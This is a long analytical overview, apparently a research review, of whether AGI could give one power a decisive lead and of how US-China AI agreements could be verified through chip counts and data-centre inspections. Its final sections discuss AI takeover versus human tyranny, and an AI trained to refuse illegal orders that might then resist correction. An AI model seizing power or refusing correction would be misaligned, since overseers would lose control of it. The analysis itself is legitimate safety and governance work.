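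METR's findings are less clear about whether Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Those developers may be slower, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. Anthropic told METR that the redacted information could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks its rivals could use what it knows.

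The speed-up may also apply to only some tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress had already sped up in 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. It warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have seen the same gain. A company could be far ahead in programming and mathematics without being much better at running factories or governing a country.

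### How close the competitors are

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. None of the three has pulled far ahead of the other two. If only Anthropic had progressed at double speed for a year, a gap should have started to show by now, so the others have probably sped up too.

The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, is easier to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

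These lags show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could leave Chinese models nine months behind.

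So far, competitors have matched new models within months. This is evidence against an unbeatable lead today, but weaker evidence against one in the future, because a three-month lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a company kept its best system private and used it only for research, its real lead could grow while its public lead stayed the same.

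### Faster economic growth

Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and one grows by 150% a year while the other grows by 100%. Each year the first multiplies its output by 2.5 and the second by 2, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.25. After ten years the first economy is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9, times as large as the second. The slower country's output has grown about a thousandfold, but it now makes up only a tenth of the combined total. At growth rates of 5% and 4%, a ninefold lead would take about 230 years.

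The example doesn't explain why the growth rates would differ for so long. Tom Davidson offers a reason in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, a country can't use extra output to buy a larger workforce. After AGI it could, by building more chips and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would get faster as the economy got bigger, so the largest economy would grow fastest.

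In a made-up example of this effect, two blocs neither trade with nor copy each other. Each bloc's yearly growth rate in percent equals its output, so a bloc with 60 units of output grows by 60% that year.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 188 | 87 | 68% |
| 4 | 3,482 | 432 | 89% |
| 5 | about 125,000 | 2,294 | 98% |

No real economy could grow as fast as the larger bloc does in the last year, but a slower version of the process would have the same result.

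Davidson thinks that for this to work, a country would have to start with more than half of the world's output, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a comparable rise could take the United States alone to about 70%.

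The leader would also have to depend less on other countries. No country can make advanced chips alone, because the essential steps are spread across many countries. American chip production, for example, needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, and to replace them the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if economies were doubling every year it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. But this argument assumes that all countries suffer equally, and a country that lost its chip supply might suffer most.

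Davidson is least sure whether the leader could stop others from copying. Even announcing a product can help competitors. OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and Davidson thinks this made similar models much easier to build. Companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. An American system might teach German workers to build robots in an existing German factory, and those robots could then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies badly wanted to make.

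Davidson therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A group that seized power in a coup might make that effort. So might an alliance of democracies trying to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, and export controls on chips are already a step in that direction.

The members of such an alliance would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Anyone who expects this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

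A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects countries to copy each other's technology much less once AI systems do the research. Human researchers would no longer know the secrets, so spies couldn't get them that way, and the commenter thinks it would be easy to stop AI systems from leaking them. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world with a long enough head start, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Keeping technology secret in this way is plausible for AI training methods, but less so for robots and other machines, which a buyer can take apart.

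### Why AGI might favour very large organisations

The effort that Davidson describes would be easier for an organisation whose members all wanted the same thing. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI could make such an organisation possible. Bigger companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, but their managers have to supervise more people, who may hide mistakes or put their own careers first. These problems grow faster than the number of employees, and at some size they outweigh the gains.

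Copies of an AI that all served the chief executive would have hardly any such conflicts, so a company could grow much larger before becoming inefficient. A government might put its whole economy under one AI for the same reason, and outcompete countries unwilling to do so.

This gives any country with good enough AI an advantage over countries that keep separate companies and human managers, but not over countries that reorganise in the same way. A single power could win like this only if its AI were clearly better or its rivals refused to copy it in reorganising. Democracies might well refuse, because the arrangement would give whoever instructed the AI control over the whole economy.

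A company could also try to outgrow the world, but it would have to start with much less. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with the best AI bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before its rivals caught up. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion worth. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would double only about once a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because an intelligence explosion in software might come first and give the company much better AI to plan the buildout.

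Even a country that outgrew all others might not stay ahead, because they could catch up once it had invented nearly everything there was to invent. Davidson thinks it could make its lead permanent by taking most of the solar system's resources while still ahead.

### A military breakthrough

An economic lead takes years to build, but a new weapon might be decisive sooner. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner imagines a leading power with impenetrable missile defences, millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Robot factories would let it outproduce its rivals as well as out-invent them.

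The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would be enough against a country with nuclear weapons. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon argues, such a country would have been almost helpless without a powerful ally.

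To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy all the submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried bombs at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them realistically. A better missile shield wouldn't be enough either, because a desperate enemy could smuggle small bombs across the border or hide them on the seabed.

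Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or the people who control its weapons. His case for deterrence is strongest when the threat is invasion, but nuclear weapons don't stop a rival from growing. To stop that growth, the leaders of a country that was falling behind would have to threaten a nuclear war that would probably kill them too, over factories or spacecraft that hadn't attacked anyone. Most countries don't have nuclear weapons, so deterrence might leave a handful of independent powers, with everyone else at their mercy.

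Turning a good design into an army would also take time, because a government has to build factories, train people or robots and settle many disputes inside its own organisations. Similarly, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American national security think tank CNAS, argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, and do so more cheaply than it could by other means. If Dai is right, AI could remove many of the internal disputes, but not the need for steel, electricity and chips.

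### What rivals would do in the meantime

If the leading power needs ten years to gain a ninefold advantage, its rivals have ten years to react. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the path to war most relevant to the AGI race is an attack meant to halt or slow a competitor's progress. The attacker could hack or bomb data centres, target power stations or assassinate researchers. As with deterrence by sabotage, leaders' beliefs about the race could matter more than the truth, because a country might attack to prevent a decisive lead that was never possible.

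Mueller also allows for a calmer response, in which China's leaders let the United States pay for the hardest research, copy the results, and count on being better at using them. They would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than target them with missiles, because destroying the research would hurt China too.

CNAS advises the American government to be ready to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. It also recommends that officials rehearse a scenario in which they have to decide when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. If both governments prepare like this, neither can expect to hold a lead for several years without interference.

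A leader that hides its progress is harder to copy, but its secrecy also leaves rivals to imagine the worst. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous part of the race is a long period in which nobody knows what capabilities the others have, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. A leader that wanted to dominate would have little reason to be open.

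### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from measuring several leading companies at once, including their unreleased models. Similar speedups across the companies would strengthen the case for lasting competition, while one company progressing much faster than the others for a year or two would strengthen the case for domination. METR's study of a single company can't distinguish between these two outcomes, and even good access doesn't settle every dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

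The lag between open-weight models and the leading models is a rougher measure, but anyone can follow it. If it stayed near three months while AI did most of the research, rivals would still be able to copy the leaders even when copying should be hardest. A lag of a year or more would suggest that the leaders had learned to protect their methods, or that their rivals had run out of chips. If a company stopped selling its best models, that would also be a warning sign, because sales are one of the main ways the technology spreads.

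For the economic route, the things to watch are how quickly robots and factories can reproduce themselves and where they are. Other countries would have time to copy the technology if the number of robots and factories doubled every year and the factories were spread over many countries, but probably not if it doubled every month and nearly all the factories were in one country. A country that could make advanced chips without foreign suppliers would also remove one of the main obstacles that Davidson describes.

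The military route is the hardest to test. If nuclear powers began hiding more weapons or moving them more often, that would show they feared a disarming strike, but not that one would work. Russia has already developed a nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A government whose AI predicted that a first strike would succeed could test that prediction only by launching one.

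## Can agreements between rivals be checked and kept?

Two governments that feared losing a race to superintelligence could agree to slow down, and both would often be better off. But no court or police force could make them keep the agreement, so each would worry that the other was secretly breaking it, or would abandon it once strong enough. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

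### Why a good deal can fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a deal is worth 50 to a government, while secretly breaking it is worth 100 if undetected but only 20 if caught, because the rival then cancels the deal and starts racing. Cheating is the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is below 62.5%, so inspectors don't need to find every violation. But if the rival would probably hesitate to respond, getting caught might be worth 45. Inspectors would then have to catch about 91% of violations to make cheating unattractive.

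Even perfect inspections wouldn't stop a country that grows much stronger than its rival from demanding new terms. Suppose two equally strong countries agree to share everything equally, and a war would destroy a tenth of it. Ten years later, one has grown so much that it would win a war four times out of five. It can now openly demand a larger share, and the weaker country can hope for only 18% to 28% of the total. A country that expects to fall behind may therefore prefer to fight at the start, when an even chance of winning would give it 45% on average. Plan A, a proposal for a joint US-Chinese slowdown, would limit economic growth to one doubling a year to prevent such shifts, according to an interview with its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

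A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argues that fear of misaligned AI would not remove the temptation to cheat. Governments that thought AI was very dangerous would agree on a stricter limit, but each could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it. Another commenter replies that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from breaking it. Fear is probably a better deterrent against a secret leap to superintelligence, which could destroy the country that attempted it, than against a small violation of the limit.

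### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Ideas are hard to inspect, so most proposals start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A would put auditors from both countries in the few factories that matter, to check that new chips go only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because each can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The countries would then move nearly all the chips to sites where the other side could send inspectors.

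How much a country can verify depends on how far its rival cooperates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods, some of which, like satellite surveillance, need no permission. Others require a country to let inspectors in, or both sides to agree on special hardware.

Inspectors who found every chip would still have to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Heim (2025) therefore separates checking that declared work follows the rules from checking that there is no undeclared work. The second is harder, because a company can show inspectors a permitted training run but can't simply show them that no secret one took place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the burden of proof is different for such negative claims.

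Engineers are working on ways to check whether data centre operators are telling the truth about what their chips are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design in which the operator declares the chips' work while devices on the network cables record the data going in and out. Separate computers then repeat some of the calculations to see whether they get the same results. If inspectors repeated one calculation in 1,000 at random, an operator who included 1,000 false ones would have a 37% chance of going undetected. With 5,000 false ones, the chance would be below 1%, and training a large model takes far more calculations than that.

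Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly share updates, which can be as large as the model itself, while answering a question involves sending only a little text. At 10 megabytes a second, an update of a trillion bytes would take about 28 hours to send. The limit would slow secret training but not prevent it, because developers already have methods that share much smaller updates less often.

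Neither country would want its rival's equipment to read its military plans or copy its best algorithms. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a system in which the checking computers can send out very little information and neither side has to trust the other's chips. Researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum version by about August 2026 but were still finishing the papers on its design. Alexander thinks the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Kokotajlo's team expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

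Present arrangements for checking AI companies are much weaker. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an evaluator at METR, describes what it took to assess the risks at four AI companies. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact whatever they had shared. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. If companies published all their research, anyone could look for risks directly, but the companies would lose some of their most valuable secrets.

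### How much computing power could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and Chinese governments could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, leaving about 1.5% that could go to a secret project. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate, which is that if China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the US clear evidence of a violation. The 1.5% figure is just above that range.

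The group modelled how AI progress depends on computing power to estimate how dangerous the hidden chips would be. In its scenario, the world has the equivalent of 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. A secret Chinese project has about 500,000, or one for every 200 used in open research. It would match the best human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. A reader asked why the project would need more than ten years when the whole industry had been only about a year away. The group replied that the project would have far less computing power, and that the plan is meant to keep new algorithms from making up the difference.

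One of the plan's authors sees governments abandoning the deal as a bigger risk than a secret project succeeding. In a comment on Mowshowitz's response to the plan (posted as thezvi), this author estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project would match top experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or become much weaker by then.

Nobody has ever tried to find all the world's AI chips, and the authors admit that their estimates are very uncertain. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites reports that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024, despite American export controls. One order, worth $120 million, was for servers with 2,400 H100s. Smuggling at the upper end of the reported range could supply the secret project in a year or two. But the US had no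 inspectors in Chinese data centres, and many smuggled chips probably went to ordinary businesses that would have to declare them under a deal. The project would also need replacement chips if, as one commenter thinks, most fail after about five years of use.

A government would struggle to get around the limits by linking up ordinary devices. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest decentralised training run so far has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

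### What a much more efficient algorithm would change

Counting chips helps only as long as powerful AI needs a lot of them. The first commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warns that researchers might discover an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. In the scenario above, an algorithm 200 times as efficient would let the secret project's 500,000 chips match 100 million chips running the old one. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which might help the project find such an algorithm.

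One commenter would restrict who can learn about new AI methods, as the US already does with nuclear weapons, and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another points out that both governments would then know about any breakthrough, and each could secretly use it. Keeping the algorithm from the public would stop a terrorist or a small company from using it, but not the two governments.

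The authors reply that Plan A does try to slow the search for better algorithms. Regulators would steer companies towards using more chips instead, and a company that had to publish its discoveries would profit less from making them. Banning researchers from talking to one another would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. On a sudden breakthrough, the author who gave the odds above says that improvements that work with far less computing power than the leaders use have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

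This is good evidence about the past, when human researchers did the searching. The same author would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to go into the search under Plan A, and there is, because the plan has billions of AI systems at the level of top experts by the mid-2030s. The plan's inspectors are supposed to keep these systems away from forbidden research, but its authors accept that alignment work would probably improve algorithms as a side effect.

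The objection therefore suggests that limits on chips will get weaker with time, but it doesn't make them useless. Alexander accepts a version of the objection in which this happens more slowly. He writes that nobody could check such a deal once university-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, so the two countries should get what they want from it within a few decades.

Another commenter doubts that governments could regulate algorithms at all. In the commenter's example, an Indian company's model seems a little smarter after a vaguely described change to its training data, and European and American companies copy the change before American officials have raised the matter. The commenter would rather destroy the chip factories and the machines used in them, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. An author says this might be as good as Plan A. The drawback is that 100,000 hidden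 chips might matter a great deal in a world with hardly any data centres, though they would give little advantage in a world full of them.

### Whether anyone would punish a cheat

Under Plan A, each country could destroy most of the other's computing power if the other cheated. Tom Davidson of Forethought asks whether a country would act in time. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Under the plan, computing power grows a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so a government that spent a weekend considering the evidence might decide too late.

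China might also decide not to act, for fear of retaliation. If it destroyed American data centres after catching the US cheating, it could expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the US from rebuilding quickly, and if the US retaliated in kind, both countries would lose most of their economies. China would also end up further behind. Davidson calculates that its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because the surviving chips would mainly be older ones that each country had kept in storage.

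Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Davidson leans towards a different plan, in which governments stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave less to destroy and more time to react, although software improvements would be more likely than hardware improvements to leak to secret projects.

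### What carries over from nuclear treaties

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Together with the earlier START treaty, it helped limit the two arsenals for decades. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

The methods of nuclear arms control would partly work for AI. Like missiles, chips are physical objects that governments can count, and inspectors can visit the places that hold them. But a chip's purpose is less obvious than a missile's, because its use can change from one minute to the next. A few hidden warheads would also have made little difference when each side had more than a thousand, whereas a small secret AI project might become much more capable by improving itself. Nuclear inspectors also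 had time to develop their methods. The first US-Soviet agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, and extensive on-site inspections came only with a 1987 treaty.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 failed for a different reason. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits, but a new US president withdrew from the deal in 2018 anyway. Plan A would have to survive several American elections and probably a change of leader in China.

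The Iran deal also aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so others would have time to respond if it broke the rules. An AI agreement would need a similar margin. Under Plan A, that margin would be more than a decade for a small secret project, but might be only days for a government that took over its declared data centres.

Kokotajlo thinks the US has a stronger reason to restrain itself now than it had with nuclear weapons. Its missiles were very unlikely to turn on it, and no president could easily have used them to become a dictator at home. His model for how rivals might work together is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. But both governments were already fighting a common enemy, and their alliance broke down soon after they won.

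### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Even if both sides could check a deal, they would still need to agree on its terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions that make Plan A attractive to China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal kept the US clearly ahead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China back.

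The US and Chinese governments have so far announced talks but no limits on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements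 released after the talks. Without a written agreement, the two sides can't settle what would count as a violation.

American companies made more specific, though voluntary, promises to their own government when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

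Binding rules exist too, but governments have imposed them without their rivals' agreement. Since November 19, for instance, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such a rule could give China a reason to negotiate, or to build its own chips faster.

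On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options.

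Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became much better at hacking or AI research. Neither company has committed to a limit.

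American companies that agreed to slow down might also break competition law. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Until companies get an exemption or guidance, their lawyers may advise against precise joint limits, and vaguer promises would be much harder to check.

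## Whose power would lead to a better future?

Even if a path is likely, peaceful and stable, whether it is worth aiming for depends largely on what the people or AI systems in charge would do with their power. Two governments could keep a treaty for a million years and still waste most of what the future could offer, for example by filling their shares of the universe with minds that suffer.

### Why a very good future may be hard to reach

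Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that people could achieve. A companion essay in *Better Futures* defends this assumption, partly by treating the value of the future as several factors multiplied together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future's value is the product of five factors: how society treats animals, how it treats digital minds, how many people live, how good their lives are, and how much of space they use well. A society that gets each of these 60% right would achieve 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the best possible future. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, it would achieve 60%. Someone who thinks a free, rich and peaceful Earth would be about as good as anything could be will reject these assumptions and find many more futures acceptable.

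People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. So the outcome depends a lot on whether people would agree on what to aim for.

### Why people may never agree

Most people agree that health and wealth are good, but these help with almost any goal, so agreement about them may not last. One person might think that only pleasure matters, and another that what matters is people getting what they want. Both would support curing diseases. Once everyone was healthy, the first might want to create beings in constant bliss with hardly any wishes, which the second might consider almost worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

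Past moral progress is weak evidence that views will converge. People sometimes change their beliefs under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pushed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other progress came from groups that protested against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't protest, and companies might design digital minds that never complain.

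Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. Getting richer may not make people much more generous. Billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

There may also be no single moral answer for people to find. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they could be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If no such truths exist, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same views after reflection. Even two people who cared only about pleasure could disagree about which of countless possible experiences was best.

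Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was valuable and doing it, though some readers of the essay's drafts thought even a dictator would. Their argument also weakens one common reason for preferring human rule to AI rule. If something about the world leads very different minds to the same moral conclusions, it might lead AI systems there too; otherwise, being human may not be enough to make people agree.

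Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even someone who expects no agreement could probably do more good by making it more likely that humanity survives and chooses well than by gaining as much power as possible. A person with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. They admit that this argument doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful, who are also best placed to seize control.

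### What groups could gain by trading

If most people never find the right values, a minority might still find them and could bargain with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely way to get close to the best future, even if the minority is as small as one person in a million.

Dividing galaxies by distance is one such moral trade, and it works because the two groups want different places. Groups that want the same places can sometimes trade by combining their goals. Suppose two groups each own 50 worlds, and one cares only about happiness while the other cares only about wisdom. A world devoted to one goal produces 1 unit of it and none of the other, while a world designed for both produces 0.8 units of each. If the groups design all 100 worlds for both goals, each gets 80 units of what it values instead of 50.

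| Arrangement | Total happiness | Total wisdom |
|---|---|---|
| Each group runs its own 50 worlds | 50 | 50 |
| The groups design all 100 worlds together | 80 | 80 |

Each group gets 60% more of what it cares about without persuading the other of anything. The deal is worthwhile as long as a combined world produces more than half a unit of what each group values. It would fail for two religions that each wanted everyone to worship only its own god, even though their values look much more alike than those of the two groups here.

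Trade helps most when one side cares a lot about something the other side can provide by giving up very little. If treating digital minds well reduced their owners' profits by 1%, a small minority who cared about those minds could pay the owners to do it. AI could also make such deals easier to find and enforce.

Very rich people might satisfy all their desires that take few resources. Some might then want to collect galaxies for their own sake, and others might want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people. The two groups would have little to trade, because each would value every extra galaxy as much as the last.

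### How threats and concentrated power could spoil it

People who can make deals can also extort each other. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover hands over some galaxies. The animal lover ends up worse off whether they give in or refuse.

Suppose people carry out threats using 1% of all resources, and everyone else uses the remaining 99% well. If harm counts as much as an equal amount of good, the future is worth 98 out of a possible 100. If harm counts a hundred times as much, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering should therefore worry more about whether a settlement stops threats than about how it divides the galaxies. Existing laws forbid blackmail, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that rival groups could agree on a legal system that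 reliably prevented all threats.

Concentrated power is a problem because a small group may include nobody with the right values. If one person in 1,000 has them, a random group of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a random group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A group that seized power would probably be less likely to include one than a random group of the same size. Leaders who negotiated a treaty in private would have a similar problem, even if they meant well.

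Spreading power widely isn't enough either, because a majority can ban something that only a minority values. The essay's example is psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have banned.

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average be 5–10% as good as it could be. His earlier estimate was below 1%, and he raised it partly because of the prospect of trade. The new estimate depends heavily on the assumption that only a narrow range of possible futures is close to the best.

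### Obedient AI and the people who give the orders

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that making AI do what people want creates a danger of its own, because aligned AI would carry out a would-be dictator's plan. Misaligned AI might seize power, but the would-be dictator couldn't rely on it to follow the plan.

Whether to use a training method that makes AI more obedient depends on how bad AI takeover and human tyranny would each be, as well as on how likely they are. Suppose a new method cuts the risk of AI takeover from 30% to 10% but raises the risk of human tyranny from 5% to 15%. The combined risk falls from 35% to 25%, but the method still does more harm than good if tyranny would be more than twice as bad as an AI takeover.

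Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers could in principle avoid this trade-off and make AI safer without making it more useful to a tyrant, but many current methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse. To reduce that risk, they recommend systems that are harder to manipulate, limits on what AI can do even if it is misaligned, and above all good governance.

Another way to reduce both risks is to train AI to refuse illegal orders, as Forethought recommends for preventing coups. But the AI would have to judge which orders to refuse, and if it judged badly, it might also refuse to let people correct it.

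### Whether a human dictator would be worse than AI

Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a human dictator would be worse than an AI takeover. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers try to reward AI only for being helpful and honest. Developers can also watch AI systems much more closely than a society can watch its members.

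But the people and AIs that would seize power matter more than the average person or the average AI. If 90 of 100 possible AI systems were kinder than almost any human, but only the other ten would take over, the kindness of the 90 would not make a takeover any better. Davidson accepts that an AI takeover would be a sign that training had gone badly wrong. But he thinks training might mainly have failed to make the AI obedient, so it might still care about much of what people care about.

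A person who seized control of the world would probably be self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI is less likely to want to hurt people for its own sake. Davidson also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes, for example in responding to threats, unless the ruler took advice from AI.

Commenters on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagree about the worst cases. One argues that training often gives AI goals nobody intended, and that such goals could easily lead to human extinction, which almost no competent person wants. Another replies that nobody has ever had absolute power, and that Hitler, who needed other people's cooperation, might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with a machine. The first commenter answers that the survivors of a tyranny could at least hope for change. That hope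 would be weaker than under past tyrants if AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely.

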